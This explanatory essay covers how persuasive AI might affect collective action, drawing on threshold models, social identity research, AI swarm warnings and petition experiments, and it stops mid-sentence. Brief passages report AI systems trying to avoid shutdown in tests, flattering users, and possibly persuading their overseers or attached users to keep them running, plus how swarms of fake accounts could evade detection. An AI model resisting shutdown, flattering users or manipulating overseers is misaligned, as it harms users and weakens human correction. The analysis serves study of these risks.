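# How persuasive AI systems influence groups and crowds

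## How groups form and when they act

Persuasive AI systems are programs that can change what people believe or do. Most today are chatbots built on large language models, which learn to write from very large amounts of text. Research on their influence has mostly studied individuals, comparing the answers of a person who talked with a chatbot about a topic with those of someone who talked about something else. But people carry out strikes, boycotts and riots and form religious movements together, and it is hard to predict what a group will do from its members' opinions alone. A chatbot could change ten thousand people's opinions without changing any group they belong to, or perhaps set off a crowd by changing very few. Social scientists developed much of the theory that distinguishes these cases long before chatbots existed.

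### Persuasion and mobilisation

Persuasion means changing what people believe or prefer, while mobilisation means getting people to act, often when they already agree. For example, a party volunteer who knocks on known supporters' doors on polling day is trying to get them to vote, not to change their minds.

Changing people's attitudes does not necessarily change their behaviour, or the reverse. *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments on petition signing. In an exploratory analysis, chatbots changed attitudes mainly among people who had not supported the cause, and behaviour mainly among people who had. Written messages can show a similar gap. *A registered report megastudy on the persuasiveness of the most-cited climate messages* tested ten well-known ways of talking about climate change on 13,544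 Americans. Six shifted several attitudes by 1 to 4 percentage points (pp; a rise from 10% to 15% is 5 pp), but none raised donations to environmental causes. Donating is a bigger step than ticking a box, so a weak message might change attitudes but not donations even if there is no deeper difference between the two.

A change in many individuals is also different from a change in a group. Suppose 500 tenants on a housing estate each privately come to think the rent is unfair. They still have no association, nobody expects a neighbour to complain, and nobody complains. A group changes when its members come to think of themselves as a "we" (its identity), come to expect different conduct of one another (its social norms), or act as members to reach a shared goal (collective action). Any of these can happen with little change in private opinion. For example, smokers who stop lighting up indoors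 because they have noticed disapproving looks may still enjoy cigarettes as much as before.

### The free-rider problem

Even if all 500 tenants want a lower rent and know how to get it, they may do nothing because of the free-rider problem. Each member of a group gains from its success whether or not they contribute, so each is tempted not to. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* gives three conditions under which the problem tends to arise: what each member receives depends mainly on what the others contribute, a member probably gives up more by contributing than they get back from their own contribution, and one person's decision has little effect on anyone else's. A tenant can reason that if the others campaign, the rent will fall anyway, and if they don't, one more evening spent on leaflets won't lower it, so it is better to stay at home. If enough tenants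 reason like this, the campaign never starts, and all of them are worse off than if all had joined.

If tenants all agree that the rent is too high, more proof of it would not make it easier to get them to act together. This is one reason to doubt that an AI system that is good at persuading people must also be good at mobilising them.

The philosopher David Hume observed in the eighteenth century that larger groups find it harder to act together. Two neighbours can agree to drain a shared meadow because each can see that the project fails if he drops out, but a thousand people cannot. The economist Mancur Olson built the first book-length study of the problem, *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), on this point. He objected to predicting a group's actions by adding up its members' interests. He argued that in a democracy, a small, tightly knit minority will tend to prevail over a larger,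 looser majority. As a remedy, he proposed giving participants a private benefit, as trade unions do when they offer members cheaper insurance.

Taken strictly, the free-rider argument predicts less collective action than there is, since people do vote, march and pay dues. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the three conditions describe a situation, and how people behave in it also depends on their psychology. Most want to be well thought of and to think well of themselves, which encourages them to contribute, though experiments suggest that this effect weakens as groups grow. Many also hate to be the "sucker" whose work others live off, and may hold back for that reason even where contributing would benefit them. Their behaviour also depends on what they know about the others and how much they trust them. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom found groups that managed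 shared natural resources without state control or private ownership, under conditions that included reliable information. So a source of advice that changed what people believed about their neighbours could increase or reduce free riding without changing their opinion of the cause.

### Social identity

Another line of work starts from the observation that people sometimes ask "what do we gain?" rather than, like Olson's tenant, "what do I gain?" Tajfel and Turner (1979), in *An Integrative Theory of Intergroup Conflict*, placed social behaviour on a line between two extremes. At one end, people deal with each other purely as individuals, as old friends or a married couple nearly do. At the other end, only their group memberships count, as with soldiers of opposing armies in battle. Tajfel and Turner thought that neither extreme occurs in pure form.

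It takes very little to make people act as members of a group. In experiments that Tajfel began in the early 1970s, English schoolboys shared out points between members of two groups, which the experimenters had formed on trivial grounds, such as which of two paintings a boy preferred. Membership was anonymous, and the groups had no history of hostility and no conflicting interests, but the boys still gave more to their own side. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science defines social identity as the part of a person's self-concept that comes from belonging to groups. Self-categorisation theory, which Turner and others developed in the 1980s, concerns which of a person's many identities is most prominent at a given moment, and how that affects them. For example, the same woman may think and act as a nurse during a pay dispute and as a Scot during a football match.

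Whether members of a group protest depends on more than their shared identity. Tajfel and Turner distinguished two beliefs about how society works. People who believe in "social mobility" think that someone unhappy with their group's position can leave the group through talent, hard work or luck. People who believe in "social change" think that individuals cannot leave, as millions of unemployed people could not in the 1930s, and they are more likely to act as members of the group. Even then, a group may accept its low status as natural. Old conflicts tend to resume when its members reject that view of themselves.

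Later research has narrowed the theory's claims. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, psychologists have largely given up the early idea that people raise their self-esteem by comparing their own group favourably with another, and they no longer expect strong identification to lead directly to favouritism, because competition increases favouritism and cooperation reduces it. Handing out points in a laboratory is also very different from joining a protest, so the experiments may not explain why people protest.

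### What predicts taking part

van Zomeren, Postmes and Spears (2008), in *Toward an Integrative Social Identity Model of Collective Action*, covered much of that distance with a meta-analysis, a study that pools the results of earlier ones. They gathered 182 samples from research on protest against a collective disadvantage and asked how well three things predicted taking part: identification with the group, a sense of injustice, and efficacy, meaning the belief that the group can change its situation by acting together. They measured each link with a correlation, r, which runs from −1 to 1, with 0 for no linear relation; by convention .30 is a medium-sized effect and .50 a large one.

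| Predictor | All measures | Attitude to protest | Intention to act | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | .38 | .49 | .37 | .30 |
| Injustice | .35 | .45 | .36 | .21 |
| Efficacy | .34 | .70 (two samples only) | .36 | .25 |

All three factors predict action, but less well as the measure gets closer to what people actually do. Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation it accounts for, so identity accounts for about 9% of the differences in behaviour and injustice for about 4%. The behaviour column uses 10 to 14 samples per row and includes people's own reports of their past actions.

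The kind of injustice and the kind of identity also matter. Feeling angry or resentful about unfair treatment predicted protest better (.49) than merely judging the treatment unfair (.34). Identifying with a movement predicted it better (.43) than identifying with the disadvantaged group (.34). A woman who thinks of herself as a feminist, for example, is more likely to march for women's rights than one who thinks of herself only as a woman. Injustice and efficacy predicted protest better when the grievance was sudden, such as a new tax or a rise in tuition fees, than when it was lasting, such as discrimination. Identity predicted protest about equally well in both cases.

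Van Zomeren and colleagues proposed the social identity model of collective action, in which identifying with a group leads people to act both directly and indirectly, by making them readier to feel a wrong done to the group (injustice) and to believe in the group's strength (efficacy). To test the model, they estimated the strength of each path using the 27 samples, with 3,084 people, that had measured identity, injustice and efficacy. Identity led to action directly at .21, to injustice at .26 and to efficacy at .19, and injustice and efficacy each led to action at .28. The indirect paths add up to about .13 (.26 × .28 plus .19 × .28). Adding the direct path gives the total link of .34 between identity and action in these samples, so injustice and efficacy account for over a third of it.

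Most of the underlying studies were surveys, and protesting may well create the identity that is supposed to have caused it. The meta-analysis therefore compared studies that could support a causal claim with those that could not. The figures for injustice and efficacy were almost the same in both sets. The figure for identity was lower in the causal studies (.30 against .41), but the difference could be due to chance. The causal evidence for identity is weaker anyway, because experimenters can seldom give people a new allegiance and mostly have to remind them of one they already hold.

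*Messaging strategies to inspire public support for the right to protest* (Ostarek, Rogers and colleagues, 2026), a study from the British research group Social Change Lab, reports a trial on efficacy. It started from the finding that 83% of people in the UK agree that everyone should be able to protest about what they care about, but 73% think protest rarely or never makes a difference. The researchers gave 3,493 UK adults a short text. Some read one of five kinds of argument for protest rights, each written in more than 30 versions so that no single wording could drive the result. A control group read something unrelated.

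Only one of the five kinds of text changed what people did. Texts that used concrete victories to show that protest works raised the share of people who clicked through to a real petition or a tool for contacting their MP by about 2 percentage points. Texts presenting protest as a basic right under threat, the message campaigners use most, made people no more willing to act than the control text did. All five kinds improved attitudes to protest rights, but the one that raised clicks improved them least. An organisation that chose its message by an opinion poll would have picked the texts about companies using the courts against protesters, which improved attitudes most but did not measurably raise clicks. The effect is small, and a click is a first step that doesn't commit anyone to anything. Still, the result fits the model, since these people mostly agreed already and many of them lacked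 a reason to think that acting was worth the trouble.

### Thresholds, and why similar crowds differ

Whether acting seems worthwhile depends partly on how many others are doing it. A worker who strikes alone is much more likely to be fired than one who strikes with a thousand others. The sociologist Mark Granovetter modeled this in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978) by giving each person a participation threshold, the number or share of others that person must see acting before joining in. At that threshold, the benefits of joining begin to outweigh the drawbacks for that person.

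In a hypothetical crowd of 100 people, each person has a threshold, the number of others who must be rioting before they join. The thresholds run from 0 to 99, with one person at each. The person at 0 breaks a window, the person at 1 sees one rioter and joins, the person at 2 sees two and joins, and so on until all 100 are rioting. If someone with a threshold of 2 replaces the person at 1, the person at 0 still breaks the window, but nobody joins because everyone else needs to see at least two rioters. The replacement raises the crowd's average threshold only from 49.50 to 49.51.

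Granovetter remarked that newspapers would report that "a crowd of radicals" had rioted in the first case, and that a lone troublemaker had acted up in front of solid citizens in the second. Both reports would be wrong about the people, because the two crowds differ by only one person in a hundred. In the first crowd, that person joined the first rioter, which led the others to join one after another.

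The general rule is short. Let r(t) be the share of the crowd acting at time t, and F(x) the share whose threshold is x or lower. Everyone whose threshold has been reached acts in the next step, so

r(t + 1) = F[r(t)],

and the crowd settles where F(r) = r, when the number acting brings in nobody new. The outcome therefore depends on the whole spread of thresholds, and the average can be a poor guide to it. The uniform crowd is an artificial case, but a bell-shaped spread can behave just as strangely. With an average threshold of 25 in a crowd of 100, Granovetter found that if the standard deviation (a measure of how widely the thresholds vary) rises slowly, the number of rioters creeps up to about six. When the standard deviation passes roughly 12.2, the number jumps to nearly 100.

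Chance can produce an equally large difference in outcome. Suppose a city's population has the uniform spread of thresholds, and crowds of 100 gather from it at random. 37% of them will have no instigator, and another 14% will have one instigator but nobody with a threshold of 1. So about half of the crowds will produce one rioter or none, though all come from the same city with the same grievances. People may also give more weight to a friend who joins than to a stranger. In simulations, adding this effect very easily changed the outcome for the uniform crowd.

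In the original threshold model, people have different thresholds, but each person joins at exactly their own number and never before. Macy and Evtushenko (2020), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, ran computer simulations in which the chance of joining instead rose smoothly as the crowd neared a person's threshold. A small amount of this randomness made crowds easier to predict, especially larger ones, because occasionally someone joins early and gets the crowd past a gap in people's thresholds. Early joiners can also start a group that has no instigator. If real people are a little erratic, a single missing person will matter less often than the textbook example suggests, and so will a single faked participant who fills the gap.

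Thresholds are also hard to measure before anyone has acted. Granovetter described one attempt, David Dozier's 1977 dissertation on the adoption of family planning in 23 Korean villages. Dozier estimated women's thresholds from 18 villages and used them to predict adoption in the other five. His predictions beat the standard method once the estimates explained more than half of the variation in thresholds, but some of the data behind those estimates could not have existed before the women made their choice. A person's threshold also doesn't show what they think is right. In one study Granovetter cites, most of the delinquent boys did not want to steal cars but joined in to keep their standing with the others.

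People respond to what they can see of others, who may be hiding what they think. The economist Timur Kuran used the term preference falsification for stating a preference in public that one does not hold, for fear of the consequences of stating the real one. Under a feared government, each opponent may suppose that nearly everyone else is loyal. The government then looks secure until a few people speak out and embolden others, and its apparent support disappears within weeks. Macy and Evtushenko list Kuran's idea among the explanations for why the Iranian revolution and the Soviet collapse surprised observers. People who hide their views from each other lack common knowledge, which exists when everyone knows something and everyone knows that everyone knows it. Suppose that 90 of 100 employees want their manager gone. If each employee learns this from a private letter, nobody can be sure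 that the others got one. If someone reads the figure aloud at a staff meeting, they all know that everyone heard it. That can be enough to get them to act if each is willing to act when the others do. Common knowledge does not solve free riding, since a person who knows that everyone else will act may be even more content to let them.

### Four sources of AI influence

AI could affect whom people see as part of their group, how wronged they feel, whether they believe action works, or how many others they believe are acting. This influence can come from four sources, which differ in whether anyone intends it and who could stop it.

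The simplest case is a person using AI as a tool. A campaigner, government or scammer instructs a system to pursue an aim, either by talking to people or by posing as many different people. The experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues are an example, because the researchers told the chatbots what to persuade people to do. Such experiments measure what a system can do when instructed, but they don't show what it does without instructions.

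Influence can also come from a company's product design. A developer decides how warm a chatbot sounds, whether it remembers its users and whether it invites them back. The developer may only want to keep subscribers, but a community of devoted users may still form around the product.

Training rewards some outputs over others, which can give a model a tendency that no one chose, such as flattering its users or, more worryingly, arguing against its own replacement. To show that a model has such a tendency, researchers have to find the behaviour where no user or operator has asked for it.

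The remaining source is the unplanned effect of many people using the same model, which can occur even if no single conversation looks like persuasion. Suppose everyone in Granovetter's second crowd, the one that stopped at a single rioter, has asked the same chatbot how risky it would be to join. The answer is slightly more reassuring than what they had believed, and each threshold above 0 falls by one. The two people who were waiting for two others now need only one. They follow the instigator, and the remaining 97 follow them.

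## Four views of what persuasive AI will do to groups

Researchers disagree about which of these kinds of influence will matter most to groups. Some expect propagandists to use AI to fake public agreement. Others doubt that better arguments can overcome the practical obstacles to persuading large numbers of people. Some worry more about chatbots that nobody has told to persuade, because people grow attached to them and rely on them. Others expect AI to help groups reason and organise. A person can consistently hold more than one of these views, and several researchers do.

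### Faked agreement

Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, made the case for the first worry in a policy article in the journal *Science*. Its 22 authors include computer scientists, psychologists and the journalist Maria Ressa. They define a malicious AI swarm as a set of AI-controlled agents, programs that can carry out a task over many steps, which

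1. keeps lasting identities and memory,
2. coordinates towards shared aims while varying its tone and content,
3. adapts in real time to engagement, to signals from the platform and to people's replies,
4. works with little human oversight, and
5. can operate on several platforms.

Older networks of fake accounts were much cruder. Their operators scheduled posts by hand and followed rigid scripts, repeating a message until a platform's algorithm treated it as popular. By contrast, an account in an AI swarm could spend months discussing plants in a gardening forum and mention a referendum only twice.

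According to Schroeder and colleagues, five advances make this possible. One person could run thousands of personas that respond to their own surroundings and only occasionally synchronise with a central program. Agents can map who is connected to whom, find receptive communities and tailor their appeals to each. Their writing can be human enough to get past detectors, which mostly flag accounts that behave too similarly to be independent. With enough feedback, they may be able to test millions of small variations of a message and spread the ones that work. And because they can run continuously, they can stay in a community long enough to change its language, its symbols and its members' sense of who they are. The article presents much of this as what could happen. Its evidence is mostly about the separate parts of a swarm, and it gives no example of a complete swarm changing public opinion.

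The argument that a swarm could fake a majority goes roughly like this:

1. People decide what to believe, and what they can acceptably say or do, partly by looking at what others seem to think.
2. Online, they judge what others think by how many different people appear to agree.
3. A swarm can produce a large number of accounts that look like different people.
4. So whoever controls a swarm can change what people believe about others, and through that what they believe and do themselves.

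The Max Planck Society's *AI “swarms” could quietly threaten democracy*, a summary of the article, describes the main danger as the impression that "everyone is saying this", which can influence people even when they dispute the individual claims. The study *Generative Propaganda* (2025) found a similar concern in Taiwan. People there worried most about the use of AI to plant and amplify political narratives, or to distract from them, and less about its ability to deceive someone with a single fake.

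Schroeder and colleagues write that citizens respond more to what their peers seem to think than to evidence, which is a stronger claim than the first premise requires. If they are wrong about this, or if people discount strangers online and look to friends and colleagues instead, a swarm would have much less power.

Faked agreement could also make groups worse at judging matters of fact. The average of many people's estimates is often better than an expert's because individual errors cancel out, but they cancel out fully only if they are independent. Suppose 100 people estimate the cost of a bridge, and each is typically wrong by £10 million. If their errors are unrelated, the average will typically be wrong by only £1 million. More generally, if σ is one person's typical error and ρ is the correlation between any two people's errors, the typical error of the average of n estimates is

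σ × √[(1 + (n − 1)ρ) / n].

With a correlation of just 0.2, the average of the 100 estimates will typically be wrong by about £4.6 million, and asking a million people would only reduce this to about £4.5 million. People who have all read the same thousand fake comments are likely to make similar mistakes. They may also repeat what they have read, adding real comments to the fake ones. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a co-author of the *Science* article, made the same point in *AI bot swarms threaten to undermine democracy*: "When one operator can speak through thousands of masks, that independence collapses."

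Schroeder and colleagues describe other ways a swarm could cause harm without faking a majority. It could tell each community a different story in that community's own style of speech, leaving the communities with too few shared facts to agree on anything. It could harass a journalist or an election official through thousands of seemingly unrelated accounts, and the target might leave public life before anyone realized the anger was fake. Operators could also fill the web with text meant for AI companies to train their models on. The pro-Kremlin "Pravda" network seems to do this already, since it copies articles across hundreds of websites that few people visit. If people learn that much of what they read online is fake, they may withdraw into private groups or listen only to people who are already famous.

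A swarm might also start collective action, which is the route closest to Granovetter's model. Schroeder and colleagues suggest that its accounts could work at the edges of a social network, where mobilisation often begins, and prompt people to act on a norm. In Granovetter's terms, the accounts would pose as the early participants others are waiting for. This should work better for a petition or an online boycott than for a riot, because fake accounts can promise to join a crowd but can't physically appear in it.

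The authors call all these routes "conditional claims". They expect harm mainly where platforms' recommendations, advertising and moderation reward coordinated messages of uncertain origin, and they think a move to smaller communities and verified news outlets could reduce it. They acknowledge that Russia's 2016 operation on Twitter had no detectable effect on opinions or turnout, but think AI could overcome some of the limits on human operators. They don't expect well-meaning swarms to cancel out malicious ones, because platforms often reward outrage and fear, and people with good intentions are less willing to impersonate others or exploit their emotions. They would rather have platforms look for suspicious coordination and make it less profitable.

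### The limits of reach, attention and trust

An AI system can be extremely persuasive and still have little influence if few people listen to it. In *Don't Panic (Yet)* (2025), Felix Simon and Sacha Altay argued that forecasts of AI upending elections had overlooked this. Simon studies AI and news at the University of Oxford, and Altay studies misinformation. They wrote that the fear of AI-generated misinformation rests on three premises: AI will increase the supply of misinformation more than the supply of reliable information, people will see the misinformation, and it will persuade them. They accepted the first premise for the sake of argument and called the second "the main bottleneck".

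How far a chatbot shifts public opinion depends heavily on its reach. Suppose it changes the minds of 10% of the people who discuss a tax with it. If one voter in 50 has that conversation, support for the tax shifts by 0.2 percentage points across the electorate. Doubling the chatbot's persuasiveness would increase the shift to 0.4 points, while getting half of all voters to talk to it would increase it to 5 points.

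Getting voters to listen is hard because they already receive more political messages than they can take in, and most are not very interested in politics. AI makes it much cheaper to write a different message for every voter, but it does not lower the cost of advertising space. PsyPost's *Are AI chatbots a threat to democracy* likewise reports that political chatbots have a limited effect because it is hard to get many people to engage with them.

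Simon and Altay also think that people who want misinformation can already find plenty of it. Someone hostile to vaccines can find anti-vaccine websites without a language model. Whether people believe a message depends partly on who sent it, so a blurry phone video shared by the BBC will convince more people than a perfect one from an unknown account. AI can't easily give that account the BBC's reputation, even if it improves the video.

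Even when messages reach voters, they seldom change many votes. Simon and Altay cite a meta-analysis of 40 field experiments in which campaign contact and advertising had, on average, no effect on which candidate Americans chose in general elections. In another experiment, a campaign showed 1.7 million persuadable voters an average of 754 advertisements each over eight months, with minimal effect. If that much repetition has so little effect, better-written advertisements may not have much more.

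Organisations can be an obstacle too. Campaigns rely on habit and gut feeling, and strategists often overrule data-based recommendations. After the 2024 US election, the Democratic-aligned group Higher Ground Labs reported that most campaign teams had used AI for routine tasks such as drafting emails and planning events. They could have tried AI-personalised messages, but many staff lacked the skills and had little guidance.

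Elections in 2024 gave this view some support. A study of 2 million WhatsApp messages in India found that fewer than two dozen of the 1,858 viral ones contained AI-generated material. Researchers at the Alan Turing Institute found only 16 viral cases of AI-enabled disinformation or deepfakes during that year's UK general election. These figures show that few people used AI for mass deception in 2024, but not that it would fail if more people tried it. They also provide little evidence about text from fake accounts that nobody has identified as AI-generated. Simon and Altay think the evidence rules out strong effects on those elections but not subtler ones.

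The evidence that AI is persuasive has since become much stronger. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, had AI systems and elite debaters, including four former world champions, try to change people's views on British policy. The AI systems moved opinion 4.6 percentage points more than the debaters did. When the researchers made the AI write as slowly and briefly as a person, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it, so its advantage seems to come largely from how much information it can supply quickly.

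These results don't refute Simon and Altay, because the researchers recruited people to have the conversations. Simon made this point about earlier experiments in a later essay, *AI is persuasive, but that’s not the real problem for democracy*. He accepted that chatbots can change minds, but argued that people outside experiments may not engage with them in the same way and will find reasons to dismiss what they dislike. He was more worried that governments, parties and news organisations would use AI carelessly and lose what trust they still have.

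Other researchers have reached similar conclusions. The UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, wrote that concern about chatbots and elections "may be somewhat exaggerated", though its study used short sessions and covered only one election in one country. Nyhan, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade*, expect AI mostly to reinforce people's existing habits. They think it will make the biggest difference to organisations that previously could not afford to produce much material or monitor what others say, and to states that can build their preferred narratives into the technology.

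Simon and Altay's case is weaker for chatbots that people already use. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues point out that hundreds of millions of people talk to general-purpose chatbots every week, sometimes about politics, so nobody has to pay to reach them. Simon and Altay reply that no AI company has said it will let political actors use its chatbot to target users, and that a company that slanted its own chatbot would risk regulation and a public backlash. They also doubt that people will adopt an AI companion's politics, since there is little evidence that people adopt their romantic partners' politics. That comparison is not very strong, because people tend to choose partners who already agree with them, which leaves little to change.

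Their argument also concerns national elections, where a campaign has to move many people. A group can be much smaller. In Granovetter's crowd, one person was decisive, so an influence too weak to show up in an election could still matter in a crowd like that. But anyone exploiting this would need to know which person to influence, and thresholds are very hard to measure in advance.

### Influence without a manipulator

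Both sides of that dispute mostly imagine someone using AI to spread a message. Other researchers think everyday use could have more influence, because people become attached to AI systems, the systems flatter them, and many people depend on the same few models.

Attachment can give people a shared interest in a company's product. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026), a study of teenagers who use AI companions, describes users copying old conversations into new accounts to keep the same characters. One considered spending money they "did not really have" to see how a companion would develop without the free version's restrictions. Attached users can also put pressure on a developer. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o, users campaigned for its return under the hashtag #keep4o, and the company restored it for paying customers. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels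 human* (Lai, 2026) found that they campaigned partly because many had formed a bond with the model. *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025), which studied users' reactions to the same change, warns that companies may keep older models for fear of a backlash, even if they know of safety problems.

AI models can also flatter users without anyone planning it. Researchers use the term "sycophancy" for a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. *When AI Says It Feels* (2026) cites evidence that sycophancy comes partly from the human ratings used in training, because people tend to prefer answers that match their beliefs. A flattering chatbot might make each member of a group more certain and less willing to compromise. But it would do the same to the group's opponents, so the overall effect is hard to predict.

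When many people consult the same model, their errors may become correlated, as they would if a swarm had misled them. In the bridge example, a mistake by a chatbot that all 100 people had asked would shift the average as much as the same error spread by propagandists. If the chatbot is usually more accurate than they are, their average may still improve, but they will be less likely to notice when the chatbot is wrong.

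A more speculative argument is that some AI characters may spread because they encourage people to spread them. Adele Lopez's *The Rise of Parasitic AI* (2025) describes a search through hundreds, perhaps thousands, of Reddit accounts for users who believed their chatbot had "awakened". Many of these users posted prompts that would produce similar characters, saved files that could restore their own, founded online communities or campaigned for AI rights. Lopez calls most of these relationships parasitic, but stresses that a parasite doesn't have to intend anything.

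Raymond Douglas's *Persona Parasitology* develops this into a theory of selection. Suppose chatbots produce a thousand different characters in a month, and ten of them suggest that the user post a prompt that recreates them. The next month, those ten will appear in new conversations, while most of the others will have vanished. After several rounds, the remaining characters will be good at getting people to copy them, though nobody designed them for that. Douglas argues that the underlying pattern of text and ideas is what spreads, and that the character is only a symptom of it. A character could therefore be sincerely kind and still belong to a pattern that harms people, so its kindness would be weak evidence that it was safe.

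Douglas also predicts which patterns will do the most harm. A pattern that spreads through a long private relationship needs the user to stay reasonably well, while one that spreads through future models' training data only needs the user to upload a manifesto, and can survive even if the user then becomes seriously unwell. Douglas therefore expects characters that get people to post a lot online to be more harmful than those that people keep to themselves. Douglas proposed that it would be evidence against strong selection if the characters still looked and behaved much alike in late 2026.

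The same reasoning could apply to overseers, the people who decide how a developer trains, releases, restricts or withdraws an AI system. Some systems already try to avoid being shut down in tests. *When AI Says It Feels* cites an explanation that doesn't require a wish to live, which is that a system can't finish its task once it has been shut down. AI systems can also out-argue experts, and overseers rely partly on what the systems write. A system might therefore persuade its overseers to keep it running, or get attached users to demand this on its behalf. Hackenburg and colleagues mention that AI systems with the wrong objectives could use persuasion to influence the people auditing them.

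There is more evidence for the premises than for the conclusion. Resisting shutdown during a task is different from persuading a committee, and users can campaign for a model without any prompting from it. Lopez looked for unusual cases, so the search can show that they exist but not how common they are. Some of the characters also seemed just to mirror their users' opinions. Simon and Altay regard intense attachment to chatbots as an exception so far. Its rarity matters less for a group than for an election, though, because a few thousand devoted users can attract a lot of attention.

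### Help for groups that want to act

The tenants who want lower rent need someone to read their leases, translate for the neighbours, write leaflets and record who has promised what. A large campaign can pay people to do this, but the tenants can't. Hopeful writers on AI and democracy argue that AI can now do much of this work cheaply, so the groups with the least money and staff have the most to gain.

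The Digitalist Papers' *Misunderstanding AI's Democracy Problem* (2026) starts from the premise that AI helps both good and bad actors do what they already wanted to do. Foreign intelligence officials can now write propaganda in languages for which they lacked good speakers, but candidates without money can also produce advertisements and have an AI system talk with voters. AEI's *AI chatbots are reshaping political persuasion* likewise expects cheap chatbots to reduce the disadvantage of poorer campaigns, though it warns that the chatbots' fluency also makes them well suited to manipulation. Nyhan and colleagues doubt that AI will change many minds, but they too expect the largest effects among actors with little capacity.

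Hopeful writers can also point to the 2024 elections. The security expert Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders, whose analysis appears in *Researchers Find Some Worry, Some Hope for AI in Democracy*, argued that the predicted "death of truth" had not happened and that AI had mattered most as a tool for mass communication. In India, which has more than 22 languages, campaigns used AI to translate their material. Simon and Altay think personalised information could help groups the mainstream media often neglect, such as linguistic minorities, first-time voters and rural voters.

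AI could also weaken the free-rider problem by making it easier to help. Suppose an evening spent on leaflets takes time and trouble that a tenant values at £20, and increases the tenant's own expected savings by £3. A selfish tenant will stay at home. If AI reduces the job to ten minutes, which the tenant values at £2, even a selfish tenant gains by helping. This only works for tasks that AI can make easier, and AI does not reduce the risk of striking or the discomfort of standing in the rain.

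AI might also help groups find out what they agree on. The neuroscientist Christopher Summerfield, a co-author of the warning about swarms, helped develop the Habermas Machine, an AI mediator that drafts statements for people who disagree. Similar tools could create common knowledge, for example by polling the 100 employees about their manager and showing all of them the result. But the employees would have to trust that the answers were real, and a few well-publicised swarms could destroy that trust. Schroeder and colleagues also say that AI tools might broaden civic participation by helping people who lack time or fluency in a language, if the tools are open about being AI and don't impersonate anyone.

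Cheap tools may not shift power towards poorer groups. Landlords can use them as well as tenants, and if both sides write better letters, neither may gain. A letter also persuades an official partly because someone took the trouble to write it, so 500 letters that took a minute each may count for less than 50 that took an hour each. The most capable systems may also remain expensive, and Hackenburg and colleagues warn that campaigns with access to them could beat rivals who have a stronger case.

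### The questions that divide them

Much of the disagreement comes down to six questions that evidence could help to answer:

- Does AI get people to act, or only to change their minds? Those who expect swarms to mobilise people and those who expect AI to help poorer groups both need it to produce action.
- Do effects on individuals add up? An influence on each person could fade or be cancelled out by opponents, as Simon and Altay would expect, or it could spread from one person to the next.
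- Do faked majorities work? The warning about swarms depends on people taking accounts they have never met as evidence of what others think, and changing their own views or conduct as a result.
- Do lasting groups form around AI systems? Scattered users who each love a chatbot are not yet a group.
- Can an AI system sway its overseers? They are few, and many of them know that a system might try to influence them, but they also have to read what it writes.
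- Is any of this new? If AI is only a cheaper version of the leaflet, the broadcast or the fake account, the record of those methods is a good guide to what it will do. If a system that can answer back, remember people and pose as a crowd works differently, that record may be misleading.

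## Whether AI gets people to act, and at what scale

Most experiments on AI persuasion measure only opinions, but a campaign also needs signatures, money or protesters. In 2026, two British projects reported on action too, and in both, AI got people to do more than they otherwise would have. But the researchers paid participants to hold the conversations, so the results apply to people who are already listening, who make up perhaps one in a hundred outside such studies.

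### Seven minutes and a petition

Hackenburg and colleagues ran their two petition experiments in September 2025 and March 2026 with 14,779 UK adults, some of whom took part in both. Each experiment used eight real petitions from British organisations, on causes such as child poverty, facial recognition, the voting system and the treatment of mother pigs.

Participants first rated the petition and the organisation behind it on seven-point scales. The treatment group then had a text conversation of about seven minutes with one of several leading models. The researchers had instructed the model to persuade them to sign without revealing that aim. A control group talked with a model about a non-political topic, such as recycling or artificial sweeteners. Everyone could then sign the petition. Participants counted as signing only if they went to a separate website, entered their name and email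 address, agreed to receive emails from the organisation and pressed the button.

The persuasive conversation raised the share of people who signed a petition by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second. The second experiment used some newer models, two different petitions and mostly new instructions, written to produce action, so it is hard to say why its effect was larger.

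The first experiment also measured other kinds of help. People who had talked about the cause gave the organisation about 8p more of their bonus. They were also 11.3 percentage points more likely to stay with the original charity when the researchers offered to send the money participants had raised to a different one. The weakest result came from the task that took effort, in which participants could raise money by clicking the screen up to 100 times. The conversation added only 2.3 clicks, and this effect was no longer statistically significant without the child poverty petition.

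These are small acts by individuals. Signing a petition carries almost no risk, and nobody in the experiments had to rely on anyone else turning up. The experiments therefore show that AI can mobilise people when taking part involves little effort or risk, but not that it can overcome the free-rider problem when taking part involves much more.

### Why agreement and action came apart

Hackenburg and colleagues found no significant correlation between a conversation type's effect on support for the petition and its effect on signing. The correlation was 0.05 across the 15 combinations of model and instructions in the first experiment, and 0.18 across the eight strategies in the second. If people act because they have changed their minds, the conversations that change minds best should also produce the most signatures.

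Facts seem to explain part of the gap between changing attitudes and getting people to act. In the first experiment, models told to supply information about the issue raised support for the petition by 0.20 standard deviations, compared with 0.07 for models with other instructions, but they raised signing by about 12 points, compared with 13 for the others. In the second experiment, the same approach was among the best at changing attitudes and the worst at producing signatures. Versions that people said they learned more from also changed attitudes more (correlations of 0.87 and 0.85), but learning had no significant relationship with signing.

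The correlations near zero are weaker evidence than they look, because they were calculated across only a few versions of the conversation. With 15 versions, a measured correlation of 0.05 is compatible with a true one anywhere from about −0.47 to 0.55. With eight versions, 0.18 is compatible with a range of about −0.60 to 0.79. The correlations also don't rule out that people who changed their minds were more likely to sign than people who didn't. The result about facts is more convincing, because it appeared in both experiments and came partly from comparing randomly assigned instructions.

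The most important finding for groups is that signing rose mainly among people who already supported the petition (those who had rated their agreement above 5 out of 7), while attitudes moved mainly among the rest. The researchers tested whether supporters' attitudes barely moved because they were already near the top of the scale, and found that this did not explain the pattern. The analysis was exploratory, so it needs repeating. If the result holds, AI could enlarge a movement without converting anyone. Opinion polls taken before and after would show little change, but more people would visibly take part. That could draw in others, because the people in Granovetter's crowd join once they see enough people taking part.

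The choice of strategy made surprisingly little difference to action:

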